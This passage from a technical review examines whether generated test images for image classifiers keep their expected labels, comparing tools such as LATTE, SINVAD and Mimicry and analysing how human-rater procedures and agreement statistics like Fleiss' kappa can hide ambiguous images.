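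The study also did not measure whether the seed's label still held, although the ratings contain much of the answer. Kang and colleagues subtracted the rival class's rating from that of the seed's class, so a positive result means that the rater still favoured the seed's class. They report that SINVAD's images leaned less towards the seed's class than those of the pixel attacks, and count this in the tool's favour, but they do not report how many images the raters assigned to the rival. The weaker leaning is a problem for testers who rely on seed-label inheritance, because the more evenly an image resembles two classes, the less reason there is to keep the seed's label. Riccio and Tonella's raters often rejected that label on MNIST.

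### LATTE takes one measured step towards another class

LATTE, which Duan and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to control the change more directly. It uses a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a fixed list of code vectors, 512 in this case. After the latent vector is changed, the model replaces it with the nearest codes from the list before decoding. Duan and colleagues expect this replacement to keep images plausible, since the decoder receives only codes it has learned to use.

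1. LATTE encodes a correctly classified seed.
2. It picks another class at random, picks an image of that class and encodes it too. This second image is the anchor.
3. It divides the straight line from seed to anchor into ten equal parts and moves E parts along it. E is the exploration degree, so the new vector is z′ = z_seed + (E/10)·(z_anchor − z_seed).
4. It replaces z′ with the nearest codes and decodes the result.
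5. If the classifier's prediction differs from its prediction for the seed, LATTE counts a failure.

LATTE takes one step per anchor and does not query the classifier on the way. The default is E = 3, which in the one-dimensional example gives a step of 1.2 when the anchor is 4 units away. That step left one seed a clear A and turned the other into something most people would call a B.

Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with SINVAD and with Mimicry, Weißl and colleagues' boundary-seeking tool, using 100 seeds per dataset and averaging over ten runs. To measure how far each failure had moved from its seed, they took the cosine distance between the two images' representations in DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. They call this distance semantic drift, and it is 0 when the representations point in the same direction.

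| | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, MNIST (LeNet-4) | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| Failures, CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| Failures, ImageNet (ResNet50) | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| Drift, MNIST | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| Drift, CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| Drift, ImageNet | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

LATTE found at least one failure for every seed, SINVAD for only 29% to 44% of them. It is harder to say what share of the images failed, because the paper gives the budget both as 10,000 images per seed and as 10,000 in total. If the total is right, about 30% of LATTE's MNIST images changed the prediction of a classifier with an accuracy of 99.04%. (LATTE also led when Duan and colleagues counted disagreements between two classifiers instead.)

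LATTE's failures also covered the widest range of new predictions per seed, which Duan and colleagues present as a strength. But LATTE moves each seed towards examples of many other classes. A classifier that correctly recognised those classes as they emerged would produce the same variety.

### Low drift is weak evidence about the label

The drift figures favour LATTE on all three datasets, but they do not show that its images kept their labels. On MNIST, LATTE's mean drift is 0.022 below SINVAD's, while the standard deviation within each tool is more than 0.05, so many LATTE images drifted further than a typical SINVAD image. Each tool also used its own generative model, and a blurry copy may add drift without changing the class.

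A bigger problem is that Duan and colleagues give no reference point for these numbers. They do not report the distance between two ordinary 4s, or between a 4 and a 9 that differ only in the gap at the top, so readers cannot tell whether 0.112 is small. The limit that Tramèr and colleagues proved also applies to DINOv2, as it does to any other distance. If DINOv2 always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, it would already be a perfect classifier.

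The experiments on E show the same trade-off. Beyond E = 5, Duan and colleagues found that images came closer and closer to the anchor and moved away from the seed, so they tested only values from 1 to 5. Failures rose with E and began to level off at 3 or 4, while drift continued to rise, to about 0.29 on MNIST at E = 5. They settled on E = 3 as a balance between the two. (For the classifier LeNet-5 at this setting, they give 2,875 failures in one place and more than 4,300 in another, without explaining the difference.)

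People stop seeing the seed's class somewhere between the seed and the anchor. The choice of E should depend on where that happens, but Duan and colleagues did not ask anyone to label the images. They rely on the drift figures and on examples that look plausible, even though an image can look plausible and still belong to the anchor's class.

### Does it help to call the failures instability?

Duan and colleagues are aware of the problem and redefine failure in response. They count a changed prediction as a sign that the classifier's decision is unstable under a small change, which indicates "excessive sensitivity", rather than as a definite error. This seems to avoid the oracle problem, since anyone can see that a prediction has changed without knowing the right label.

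LATTE counts the same images as failures whether the new prediction is compared with the old prediction or with the seed's label, because all its seeds are correctly classified (h(x) = c(x)). The paper also describes these failures as misclassifications and bugs, so it does not consistently treat them as only changes in prediction.

Calling a classifier too sensitive because its prediction changed still assumes that the generated image belongs to the seed's class, since otherwise the classifier need not have kept its prediction. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) similarly notes that when two nearby images have different correct labels, a classifier must change its prediction between them to be right about both.

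Stability alone is easy to achieve. A digit classifier that labels every image "3" never changes its prediction, so LATTE would find no failures in it, though it is wrong about roughly nine digits in ten. LATTE would count a failure against a perfect classifier whenever a step changed the class. Tramèr and colleagues found a less extreme case in a real model, which provably keeps the right prediction on 87% of the MNIST test images as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4. They then altered images within this limit to change the digit. The model's predictions matched people's labels on only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand, because it had learned to ignore changes that alter the digit.

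Even if a failure is read only as a sign of instability, the number of changed predictions does not by itself show which of two classifiers is better. LATTE's images do not depend on the classifier, so two classifiers can be tested on the same images, including the same ones that have lost their seed's label. The better classifier should change its prediction less often on images that kept their class, but more often on images that changed class. In each of the three pairs that Duan and colleagues tested in this way, the more accurate classifier had more failures: LeNet-4 more than LeNet-5, VGG16 more than ResNet18, and ResNet50 more than VGG19. A tester who took fewer failures to mean higher quality would have preferred the less accurate classifier each time. Three pairs are weak evidence, however, and two of the gaps are small. With SINVAD and Mimicry, the order was reversed on ImageNet.

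Instability can be worth knowing about even when no answer is wrong. If two nearly identical images get different classes, a user may want a warning for both. Treating them as doubtful in this way requires evidence that they are doubtful. To count the change as a defect, a tester needs evidence that the correct class stayed the same. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses human judgments of label preservation for this purpose. The same check would take little effort for LATTE. Raters could label a hundred of its images at each value of E from 1 to 5, and the tester could then choose the largest step at which they still see the seed's class.

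## Does telling the generator which class to draw settle the label?

A tester who asks a class-conditional generator for a 9 can take "9" as the expected label. The tester needs no labelled seed image and doesn't have to judge how far an image may move from its seed. Several test-generation tools used class-conditional generators before Kang and colleagues suggested one for SINVAD.

### How the class enters the generator

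A conditional VAE receives the class label as an extra input to both the encoder and the decoder during training. To make a new image, the tester needs only the decoder, which takes a random latent vector and the chosen label.

In a conditional GAN, the generator and the discriminator both receive the label. The discriminator can therefore learn to reject a realistic 4 labeled "9", so the generator has to make images that match their labels for the discriminator to accept them. An auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) adds a separate classifier and trains the generator to make images that this classifier assigns to the requested class. Maryam and colleagues give Stable Diffusion prompts that describe both the kind of image and the class.

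Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, state the assumption that makes the requested class a safe label. Let o(x) be the label that people would give an image x, and g(z, y) the image that the generator makes from latent vector z and class y. An ideal generator satisfies

o(g(z, y)) = y for every z and every y.

The classifier would then be wrong whenever it predicted a class other than y for an image generated from z and y, even if the image resembled nothing in the dataset. Song and colleagues give the example of someone trying to fool a car, who can put stickers on an existing stop sign or make a new one with a different size and font. Seed-label inheritance covers only the first case, because the new sign has no seed image from which to inherit a label.

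### Rare drawing errors can cause many false alarms

Real generators sometimes draw the wrong class or nothing recognisable. Even rare failures matter a great deal when the classifier is good.

Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 1% of its images, and the classifier reads those digits correctly but misreads 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 images, the tester gets 99 genuine errors and 100 false alarms. If a better classifier misreads only 0.1%, the genuine errors fall to about ten, while the false alarms stay at 100. Even without any search, false alarms make up a large share of the results because the tester looks only at images where the requested and predicted digits differ.

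In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) built a generator from two conditional VAEs, the second of which learns the latent vectors of the first. For each image, their program picked a class at random, drew a latent vector of 32 numbers and reported a failure if the classifier's prediction differed from the chosen class. In a second experiment, they used a search to choose the latent vector. They collected 1,000 failures with each method for two classifiers, one for MNIST (99.15% accuracy) and one for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing (92.71% accuracy). People then judged whether each image and its label formed a valid pair.

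| | Images generated | Reported failures | Upheld by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random vectors | 300,256 | 1,000 | 663 |
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 1,000 | 310 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random vectors | 12,128 | 1,000 | 687 |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 1,000 | 542 |

With random vectors on MNIST, human judges rejected 337 of the reported failures, roughly one in 900 of all the images generated. That rate is low, but genuine classifier errors were also rare, at about one image in 450, so a third of the reported failures were false alarms. The true rate of bad images must be higher than one in 900, since nobody checked the images on which the classifier agreed with the requested class. The judges rejected unrealistic images as well as wrongly labelled ones, so the figures show what share of reported failures were confirmed, but not how often the generator preserved the label.

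Images like those in both datasets are easy to generate. Byun and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 and a set of runway photographs for taxiing aircraft, but their generators could not reliably produce realistic images for either, and they left those two datasets out of the results.

Stable Diffusion seems to generate handwriting less reliably than photographs. Maryam and colleagues requested 100 MNIST digits as seeds, and their classifier gave 13 of them a different label from the one requested. A classifier with 99.46% accuracy would mislabel about one ordinary digit in 200, so many of the 13 were probably not clear examples of the requested digit. They suspect that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on colour images, adapted poorly to greyscale. The classifier may also have mislabelled some correctly drawn digits because their style was unfamiliar.

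### Even a faithful generator can draw a 4 that people read as a 9

The class requested from a generator is somewhat like the digit a person means to write, which readers cannot see. Some people write 4s that everyone else reads as 9s, and a generator that has learned their handwriting faithfully will sometimes produce such a digit when asked for a 4.

In the one-dimensional example, a perfect generator asked for class A returns values of z from the normal distribution centred on −2. About 2.3% of them lie above zero, where most people see a B. The ideal classifier also predicts B there, so the tester reports a failure each time. On average, only about a quarter of people would label these images A. The generator's output is correct, since z did come from class A, but the expected label is still a poor guide to what people see in these images.

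### What a search does to the request

The unusual latent vectors that a search targets are rare in the generator's training, which pairs each class label with vectors drawn from a normal distribution. In a two-dimensional example from Byun and colleagues, the density at (3, 3) is about 3,000 times lower than at (1, 1). Nothing in the training ensures that the label still controls the image for such unlikely vectors.

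Byun and colleagues search for images that maximise the classifier's uncertainty, which they measure by switching off random parts of the network and seeing how much its outputs vary. They also add a plausibility term, the sum of exp(−uᵢ²) over the entries of the latent vector u, to keep u near the centre. The two goals conflict, and on MNIST the share of upheld labels fell from 66% with random vectors to 31% with the search. They attribute the drop to less realistic images, but some of the rejected images may instead have been ambiguous digits, which a search for uncertainty should also favour.

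The search needed far fewer images, but it was slower because measuring uncertainty takes many predictions. Checking a pair took a person 1.7 seconds on MNIST. Each confirmed failure took about 3 seconds of combined computer and human time with random vectors and 9 with the search.

Clamping offers only partial protection because it limits each entry of the vector separately. In the MNIST GAN of Maryam and colleagues, a typical random vector of 100 entries has a length of about 10. If each entry may go as high as 4, a vector can reach a length of 40 with every entry still within the limit. Such a vector would almost never have occurred in the generator's training.

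### Song and colleagues add a second classifier

Song and colleagues tried to hold the image in the requested class during the search. They used an AC-GAN and minimised the sum of three terms. For a requested class y, a wrong class t that the attacker wants the classifier to predict, and x = g(z, y), these are:

- −log f(t | x), where f(t | x) is the tested classifier's score for t. It falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class.
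- λ₁ times the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) over the entries of z. This is a penalty for moving any entry more than ε from its random starting value zᵢ⁰.
- −λ₂ log a(y | x), where a(y | x) is the AC-GAN's own classifier's score for the requested class. It falls as that classifier becomes surer that the image shows y.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Song and colleagues hoped that the two classifiers would make largely unrelated errors, so that an image the auxiliary classifier still labels as a 9 would usually be a 9.

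They tested this on two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, meaning that for many images there is a proof that no change of at most 0.1 per pixel can cause a wrong prediction. For each digit and classifier, they generated 1,000 images that were meant to show that digit but that the classifier classified as anything other than that digit. Five crowdworkers labelled each image with a digit or "N/A", and they took the majority answer as the label. On real MNIST digits, this procedure gave the official label 99.6% of the time.

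The majority of raters upheld the requested digit for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. The digit 1 was the exception, with only 48.3% and 57.3% upheld, while for 8 the rate was above 96% for both classifiers. A 1 is a single stroke, so perhaps a search can change little about it without turning it into something else.

Song and colleagues call these percentages success rates and present them alongside the certified limits, under which a pixel attack could succeed on at most 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. The two kinds of figure measure different things, because every generated image had already fooled the classifier. The 88.8% is the share of reported failures that people confirmed, not the share of new digits that the classifier misreads.

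The confirmed share is still much higher than the 31% that Byun and colleagues got from their search. The auxiliary classifier may explain part of the difference. The search goals may also matter, since Song and colleagues looked for confident wrong predictions and Byun and colleagues looked for uncertain ones. The two groups also tested different classifiers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed.

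The generator was trained to produce images that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class, so the classifier's agreement is not an independent check on the label and should not be relied on too heavily. *AT-GAN* (2019), which proposes a rival attack, argues that this agreement cannot ensure a realistic image and that the method therefore needs human evaluation. Song and colleagues agreed that people had to check the labels. They also chose datasets with easy labels (digits, house numbers and the gender of faces) and avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST as more ambiguous.

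### A requested seed with an inherited label

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, combine a class request with seed-label inheritance. They use BigGAN, a large conditional GAN, to generate a seed image of a given ImageNet class. Then they add small numbers to the outputs of the generator's early layers, which tend to control the shape and position of objects, and adjust them until the classifier predicts another class. The result keeps the requested label as long as the overall size of the additions stays below a limit.

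In earlier experiments by the same group, people judged that around 80% of the generated images kept the seed's label. Dunn and colleagues consider this "certainly high enough" for their purpose, and they may be right. They wanted to detect faults they had planted, such as a classifier that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. If a tool repeatedly makes this classifier err by changing the sky, the tester learns about the fault even if one image in five no longer shows a castle. A tester who wants to count errors would have to find and remove those images.

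The 80% may also not carry over to other classifiers. Dunn and colleagues found that they could leave out a penalty on the size of the additions, because these start at zero and grow slowly until the prediction changes. If a classifier is harder to fool, the additions will grow for longer, and the image will be more likely to lose its class. The tester could prevent this with a strict limit on their size, but would then find fewer failures.

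### Turning down the prompt

Diffusion models have a control for how closely an image follows its request, the guidance scale. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion normally predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the results:

ε = ε_without + s · (ε_with − ε_without),

where s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the model uses the prediction with the prompt as it is. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. A high value keeps the image close to the prompt but reduces variety and can harm image quality.

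Maryam and colleagues set s to 3.5 when generating seeds and 1.4 when mutating them. They write that this choice promotes "label adherence during mutation" and diversity among seeds. But by their own description of s, a lower value loosens the connection to the prompt, so the choice should do the opposite. Either they swapped the two purposes in this sentence or their preliminary experiments showed something surprising. They don't report how well images kept their class at each value.

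If the settings are as described, the search explores the latent space when the prompt has the least control over the result, so a mutation can more easily change the image's content, including its class. The prediction may also change before any mutation, because the classifier approves each seed at 3.5 but the same vector gives a different image at 1.4. This might help explain why, with the smaller starting step, the search reported failures for 44 of 87 diffusion seeds on MNIST but only 4 of 99 VAE seeds. The diffusion model's much longer latent vector could also explain the difference. A tester could check for changed predictions by rendering every seed at 1.4 before mutation and discarding those the classifier no longer gets right.

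### Mimicry mixes two requests

Mimicry, the boundary-testing tool of Weißl and colleagues, uses a conditional StyleGAN to turn random noise and a class into a layered code.

1. Mimicry requests the source class, say 5, and gets a code w₀ for an image that the classifier reads correctly.
2. It looks up the class with the second-highest score, say 6, and requests a code w_r for this rival.
3. It mixes the two codes as w′ = κ·w₀ + (1 − κ)·w_r, with a separate weight κ for each layer.
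4. An optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise |s₅ − s₆| / (s₅ + s₆), where s₅ and s₆ are the classifier's scores for the two digits. The result is zero when the scores are equal. A second goal favours combinations of weights unlike earlier ones.

If every κ is 1, the image follows the request for a 5, and if every κ is 0, it follows the request for a 6. Any other setting mixes the two requests, and neither determines what the image shows. Mimicry deliberately searches for such mixtures. A tester can still use "5" as the expected label, but this is a convention based on where the search began.

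Weißl and colleagues asked crowdworkers which classes they saw in ten images per tool and dataset. The workers could tick every class they recognised or say that none applied. About 20 people per dataset passed the attention check. The table gives the results for Mimicry.

| | Source class | Rival class | Any class in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 41.7% | 28.0% | 94.4% |
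| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% |

People almost always saw a digit in the MNIST images, but they chose the rival class nearly as often as the source class. On SVHN, they chose the rival class more often than the source class. On each of these datasets, most of the failures would be doubtful if a tester treated the source class as the expected label.

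The near-tie on MNIST could mean that Mimicry produces ambiguous digits, or that it produces an even mixture of clear 5s and clear 6s. Both would give the same averages, so one would need the answers for each image to tell which. With only ten images, each one can also shift a percentage by up to ten points.

On ImageNet, most people who recognised something ticked neither the source class nor the rival class. Weißl and colleagues suggest that mixing features from two classes can create unfamiliar objects. The choice of classes may also have contributed, because the ten included three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, which many people cannot tell apart. A comparison with unmixed StyleGAN images would have shown how much of the confusion came from the mixing.

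Mimicry's conditional generator did not guarantee better labels than tools without one. On MNIST, raters chose the source digit for 46% of Mimicry's images, 69% of DeepJanus's and 36% of SINVAD's. On ImageNet, SINVAD did slightly better than Mimicry (24.3% against 18.8%), apparently because it mostly blurred the original photograph and left the object recognisable.

Merabishvili and colleagues mixed in less of the rival's code. Their version searches for the smallest share that changes the prediction, and also requires the result to stay visually close to the source image. Without truncation, which moves codes towards the average, two assessors accepted the source class for 11 of 25 images on MNIST, 23 of 25 on Fashion-MNIST and 13 of 25 on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST result was much higher than Mimicry's 41.7%, but MNIST hardly changed. These assessors answered a different question, whether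 the image was a valid example of the named class, and saying yes to that may be easier than picking the class from a list.

### Deriving the label from a written requirement

*RBT4DNN* (2025) replaces the bare class name with a two-part requirement. The precondition describes what the image contains, and the postcondition specifies what the network may output. For a digit classifier, a requirement might be that if the image shows a 7 with a bar through it, the output must be "7". The tool generates images from the precondition with a latent diffusion model and checks the network's output against the postcondition.

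A postcondition makes the tester's expectation explicit, and it need not name a single class. For a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, it could allow either digit and reject the other eight. For a driving system, it could forbid acceleration when a car is close ahead, without specifying exactly how hard to brake.

But a written requirement still gives no rule for deciding whether a particular image shows a barred 7. The generator has to draw what the precondition describes, and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* points out that handcrafted prompts cannot guarantee this. *RBT4DNN* reports that its images are consistent with their preconditions, but also lists better training of the diffusion models as a way to lower the rate of false positives. A longer description may be harder to satisfy, since the image must contain the bar as well as the 7. But it lets the tester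 ask a rater narrower questions, such as whether the bar is there, which the rater can answer without knowing what the network predicted.

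## How are human raters asked, and what can their answers show?

Only people looking at the images can confirm the expected label, however the tester chose it. The question these raters are asked and the rule for combining their answers affect what the answers can show. Some common choices of question or rule make an ambiguous image look clear.

### Three procedures

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two workers answered each of the 110 surveys, and each image appeared in only one survey. For digits and house numbers, workers chose one of the ten classes or an option such as "Not a handwritten digit". ImageNet has a thousand classes, so workers chose from only four options for its images: the expected class, the class the classifier predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects".

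Maryam and colleagues followed the same scheme with 182 surveys and 364 workers. Their ImageNet list was longer because it named the expected class and the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often.

Raters in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, which presents a tool called HyNeA, saw each image with the name of an ImageNet class and answered Yes, No or Unsure when asked whether the class was present. They also rated the image's realism from 1 to 5. The study used two sets of 22 images, each with one attention check. Eleven people gave valid responses for one set and nine for the other.

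| | Riccio and Tonella | Maryam and colleagues | HyNeA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 220 | 364 | 20 |
| Raters per image | 2 | 2 | 9 or 11 |
| Question | Which class? | Which class? | Is this class present? |
| Options for ImageNet | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Option for doubt | none | none | "Unsure" |

### What the answer format hides

In the first two studies, a rater who hesitates between a 4 and a 9 can pick only one of them, and the answer then looks the same as a confident one. Some raters may choose "not a digit" instead, and the ambiguous digit then counts as invalid. Riccio and Tonella's definition of a valid image depends on confidence, but their question did not ask about it, although the one in their DeepJanus study did. Weißl and colleagues let raters tick several classes, so a single rater could report that an image was ambiguous.

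A short list makes it easier to pick the expected class by luck. A worker choosing at random would pick it one time in four on Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet list and one time in 11 on the longer one. The list can also give workers a hint about the expected class. In Riccio and Tonella's study, that class was "pizza" for every ImageNet image and "5" for every digit, so a worker who noticed the pattern might have started to read unclear images that way. A worker who chooses "Another real-world object" may have seen something from the other 998 classes or something the classifier was never meant to recognise, so the answer doesn't show whether the image is valid.

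Naming the class in the question is a stronger hint. A person who would call a picture "some kind of fish" might well say Yes when asked if it shows a stingray. HyNeA's ten classes, like Mimicry's, included several sharks and rays, and a rater who can't tell them apart has little reason to say No. The study did not compare this question with an open list, so the size of the effect is unknown. The question also always named the expected class, so a rater who said Yes to everything would have confirmed every image. Adding some clear pictures for which the right answer is No would identify such raters.

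The study uses the share of "Unsure" answers as its ambiguity score. This measures doubt within individual raters but misses disagreement between them. If six of ten raters answer Yes and four answer No, the score is zero. Raters may also choose "Unsure" because the image has no recognizable shape or because they don't know what an electric ray looks like, and neither reason makes the image ambiguous between two classes.

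Unsure answers seem to have affected the label preservation score too. The means and standard deviations in the study are almost exactly what they would be if each Unsure counted as half a Yes, although the study does not state such a rule. Under that rule, an image that every rater marked Unsure would score 50%, the same as one that half the raters marked Yes and half marked No.

### Two raters and an image that splits people 60/40

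Suppose 60% of people would call an image a 9, the expected label, and 40% would call it a 4. Two raters answer independently.

- Both choose 9 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
- Both choose 4 with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- They agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and give different answers with probability 0.48.

More than a third of such images would therefore pass as confirmed failures, although four in ten people see a 4. If a tool reports 100 failures, half of them perfectly clear 9s and half 60/40 images, two raters would confirm about 68, of which about 18 would be ambiguous.

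The result also depends on how a study treats images on which the raters disagree. Riccio and Tonella discarded an image if one worker assigned it a class and the other called it invalid. This removes many of the images that people find hard to interpret, which are the most likely to be ambiguous. In their sample of 20 ImageNet images from SINVAD, the workers agreed about validity on only ten and judged six of those valid, which gives the reported figure of 60%.

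Maryam and colleagues write that they also excluded disagreements, but their validity percentages are shares of all reported failures. For one tool on MNIST, they divide 73 valid images by 99. Calculated this way, SINVAD's result would be six out of 20, or 30%. The two studies' validity percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

Two workers can also disagree about the class, with one answering 4 and the other 9. Both consider the image valid, so it stays in the validity count, but neither study explains clearly how it counts such splits when measuring label preservation. For a batch made up entirely of 60/40 images, label preservation would be 36% if splits counted against the expected label, and 69% (0.36 / 0.52) if the tester left them out.

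### Would five raters be better?

A tester with five raters can require that either a majority or all of them choose the expected label. The probability that exactly k of the five choose it is C(5, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(5 − k), where p is the share of people who would choose that label and C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of five. For p = 0.6, the probability of a majority is the sum of the terms for three, four and five raters, 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

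| People who would choose the expected label | Both of two raters | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 36% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | 64% | 94% | 33% |
| 95% | 90% | 99.9% | 77% |

A majority of five confirms the 60/40 image almost twice as often as a pair of raters does. Majority voting is meant to find the most popular label, which here is 9, so this isn't a flaw in the method. But a majority vote can't establish that an image is unambiguous. Song and colleagues used one in the study described above, so some of the images they counted as successes may have divided people.

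Requiring unanimity is much stricter. It accepts only 8% of the 60/40 images, but it also rejects 23% of the images that 95% of people would label as expected. A clear digit could easily get only 95% agreement if one answer in 20 is a misclick.

It is better to publish the counts, so that readers can tell an image with a 5–0 vote from one with a 3–2 vote. Five answers still give only a rough estimate of how raters would split on a single image. If 60% of raters would choose one label and 40% another, the standard error of the estimated share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 22 percentage points. With 51 answers, it falls to 7 points.

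These calculations assume that the raters neither influence each other nor share any outside influence. In practice, raters of the same image see the same list of options and often the same neighbouring images. If these push the raters towards the same answer, the raters will agree more often than the table suggests, even though the image is no clearer.

### Keeping careless answers out

Both Mechanical Turk studies required workers to have an approval rate (the share of their previous work that clients had accepted) above 95%. Each survey also contained one attention check, an image with an obvious answer, and the researchers dropped anyone who got it wrong. Someone clicking at random would pass a check with 11 options one time in 11. The approval requirement probably excludes most such people, but the rate is based on other tasks, and one obvious image can't detect a worker who rushes only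 the difficult images.

Some researchers repeat images to check raters' attention and consistency. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), each participant saw a batch of 27 images, two of which were repeats. The researchers never excluded a participant for low accuracy alone, because accuracy is measured by assuming the dataset's label is correct, and they wanted to keep people who saw the images differently. The same caution applies to testing, because if testers remove raters who often reject the expected label, the remaining raters will confirm more failures regardless of what the images show.

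Researchers can also train raters. For *Is one annotation enough?* (2022), four people sorted scans of mouse bone after a domain expert had given them reference images and explained the classes. The researchers then checked that each rater did about as well as the expert did when his labels were compared with his own earlier ones. This is a sensible target because even an expert may label the same scan differently the second time. Similar training would help with sharks and rays. It would be less suitable for digits, where the tester wants to know how ordinary readers see a shape, and training could teach them the expected answer.

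### Fleiss' kappa

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if most answers fall into one category. Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Suppose n raters label each image, and n_ij of them put image i in category j. The share of rater pairs that agree on image i is

P_i = (Σ_j n_ij² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

Let P be the average of P_i over all images, and p_j the share of all answers that fall into category j. If raters ignored the images and answered at random in these proportions, two of them would agree with probability P_e = Σ_j p_j². Kappa is then

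κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

It is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as would be expected by chance. In the following invented example, five raters answer Yes or No for four images in each of two sets.

| | Set A, Yes–No | Set B, Yes–No |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 5–0 | 4–1 |
| Image 2 | 0–5 | 4–1 |
| Image 3 | 3–2 | 1–4 |
| Image 4 | 2–3 | 0–5 |

Five raters form ten pairs. In a 3–2 split, three pairs agree on Yes and one on No, so the share of pairs that agree is P_i = 4/10 = 0.4. For set A, the mean share is P = (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7. Half of all answers are Yes, so the agreement expected by chance is P_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40.

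Set B also has P = 0.7, and its kappa is 0.39. But set A has two clear images and two that divide raters almost evenly. In set B, every image has a clear majority. Three have one dissenting answer each, and all three answers could come from the same careless rater. Kappa cannot distinguish these cases because it does not use the pattern of disagreement across images or raters.

Kappa can also be low when raters hardly disagree. If five raters all answer Yes for nine images and split 3–2 in favor of Yes on a tenth, 94% of answer pairs agree, but kappa is only 0.22 because nearly every answer is Yes, which makes chance agreement very high.

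HyNeA's raters had a kappa of 0.336, which many researchers would call "fair" agreement. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* acknowledges that low agreement may come from poor responses or from images that people cannot interpret reliably. It gives one value for all the tools, so we can't tell which tool's images caused the disagreement. It also doesn't specify whether the value is for the class question or the realism ratings. If it is for the class question, the shares of each answer imply that two raters agreed about 64% of the time. Only 2.5% to 7.5% of the answers were Unsure, depending on the tool, so most of the disagreement must have been between Yes and No, which the ambiguity score doesn't count.

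A tester can include ordinary pictures to find out whether disagreement comes from the raters or the images. If raters agree on the ordinary pictures but not on the generated ones, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

### How much do people disagree about ordinary images?

The largest relevant dataset is CIFAR-10H, from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). It contains 511,400 human answers for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. Each participant sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with the labels in shuffled positions, and saw an obvious image every 20 trials as a check. The researchers removed the 14 of 2,571 participants who got fewer than 75% of these checks right. Each participant saw about ten checks, so someone clicking at random would have had less than one chance in a million of passing.

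Most of the images were easy. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* counts 886 images whose answers have an entropy of at least 0.25. This threshold is low, since with natural logarithms 51 people reach it if 47 choose one class and four choose another. On the 91% of images below it, at least 93% of people chose the same class, so two raters would agree at least 86% of the time.

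*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) also finds that labelers agreed unanimously on more than 80% of the images, and that agreement was at most 90% on 441 images. But it turns the ten-way choice into a separate yes-or-no problem for each class, so these figures may not apply exactly to the original question.

A few images are much harder. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes an image of a frog that one person called a horse and another a deer, while everyone else saw a frog. People did not agree at all on another image, of a deer, and its official label could not be recovered from their answers. The difference between these two cases is obvious with about 50 answers per image, but with two raters both could appear as a single disagreement.

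CIFAR-10H is a useful baseline for generated CIFAR-10 images, but not for every dataset or task. *CROWDLAB* (2022) calls its level of agreement unrealistically high for typical labelling work, because the images are easy and the number of raters is unusually large. Peterson and colleagues, however, chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution would produce some variation, and they expected even fewer errors on sharp photographs of clearly distinct objects. CIFAR-10H participants also had no "none of these" option, so the data can't show how often people would call an ordinary image invalid. The kind of task also matters. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) treats CIFAR-10H as an objective task and also studies FER+, where between three and ten people assign each face one of eight expression labels. Raters can be expected to disagree more on FER+, however good the pictures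 are.

A tester therefore needs a baseline from the same dataset, with the same question and similar raters. None of the three studies compared above has one. Apart from the attention checks, they did not show raters unmodified dataset images or generated images that the search had not yet changed. Song and colleagues did test their procedure on real digits, and Kang and colleagues mixed real images into their surveys. Byun and colleagues included images from random latent vectors, but only those that the classifier had misclassified.

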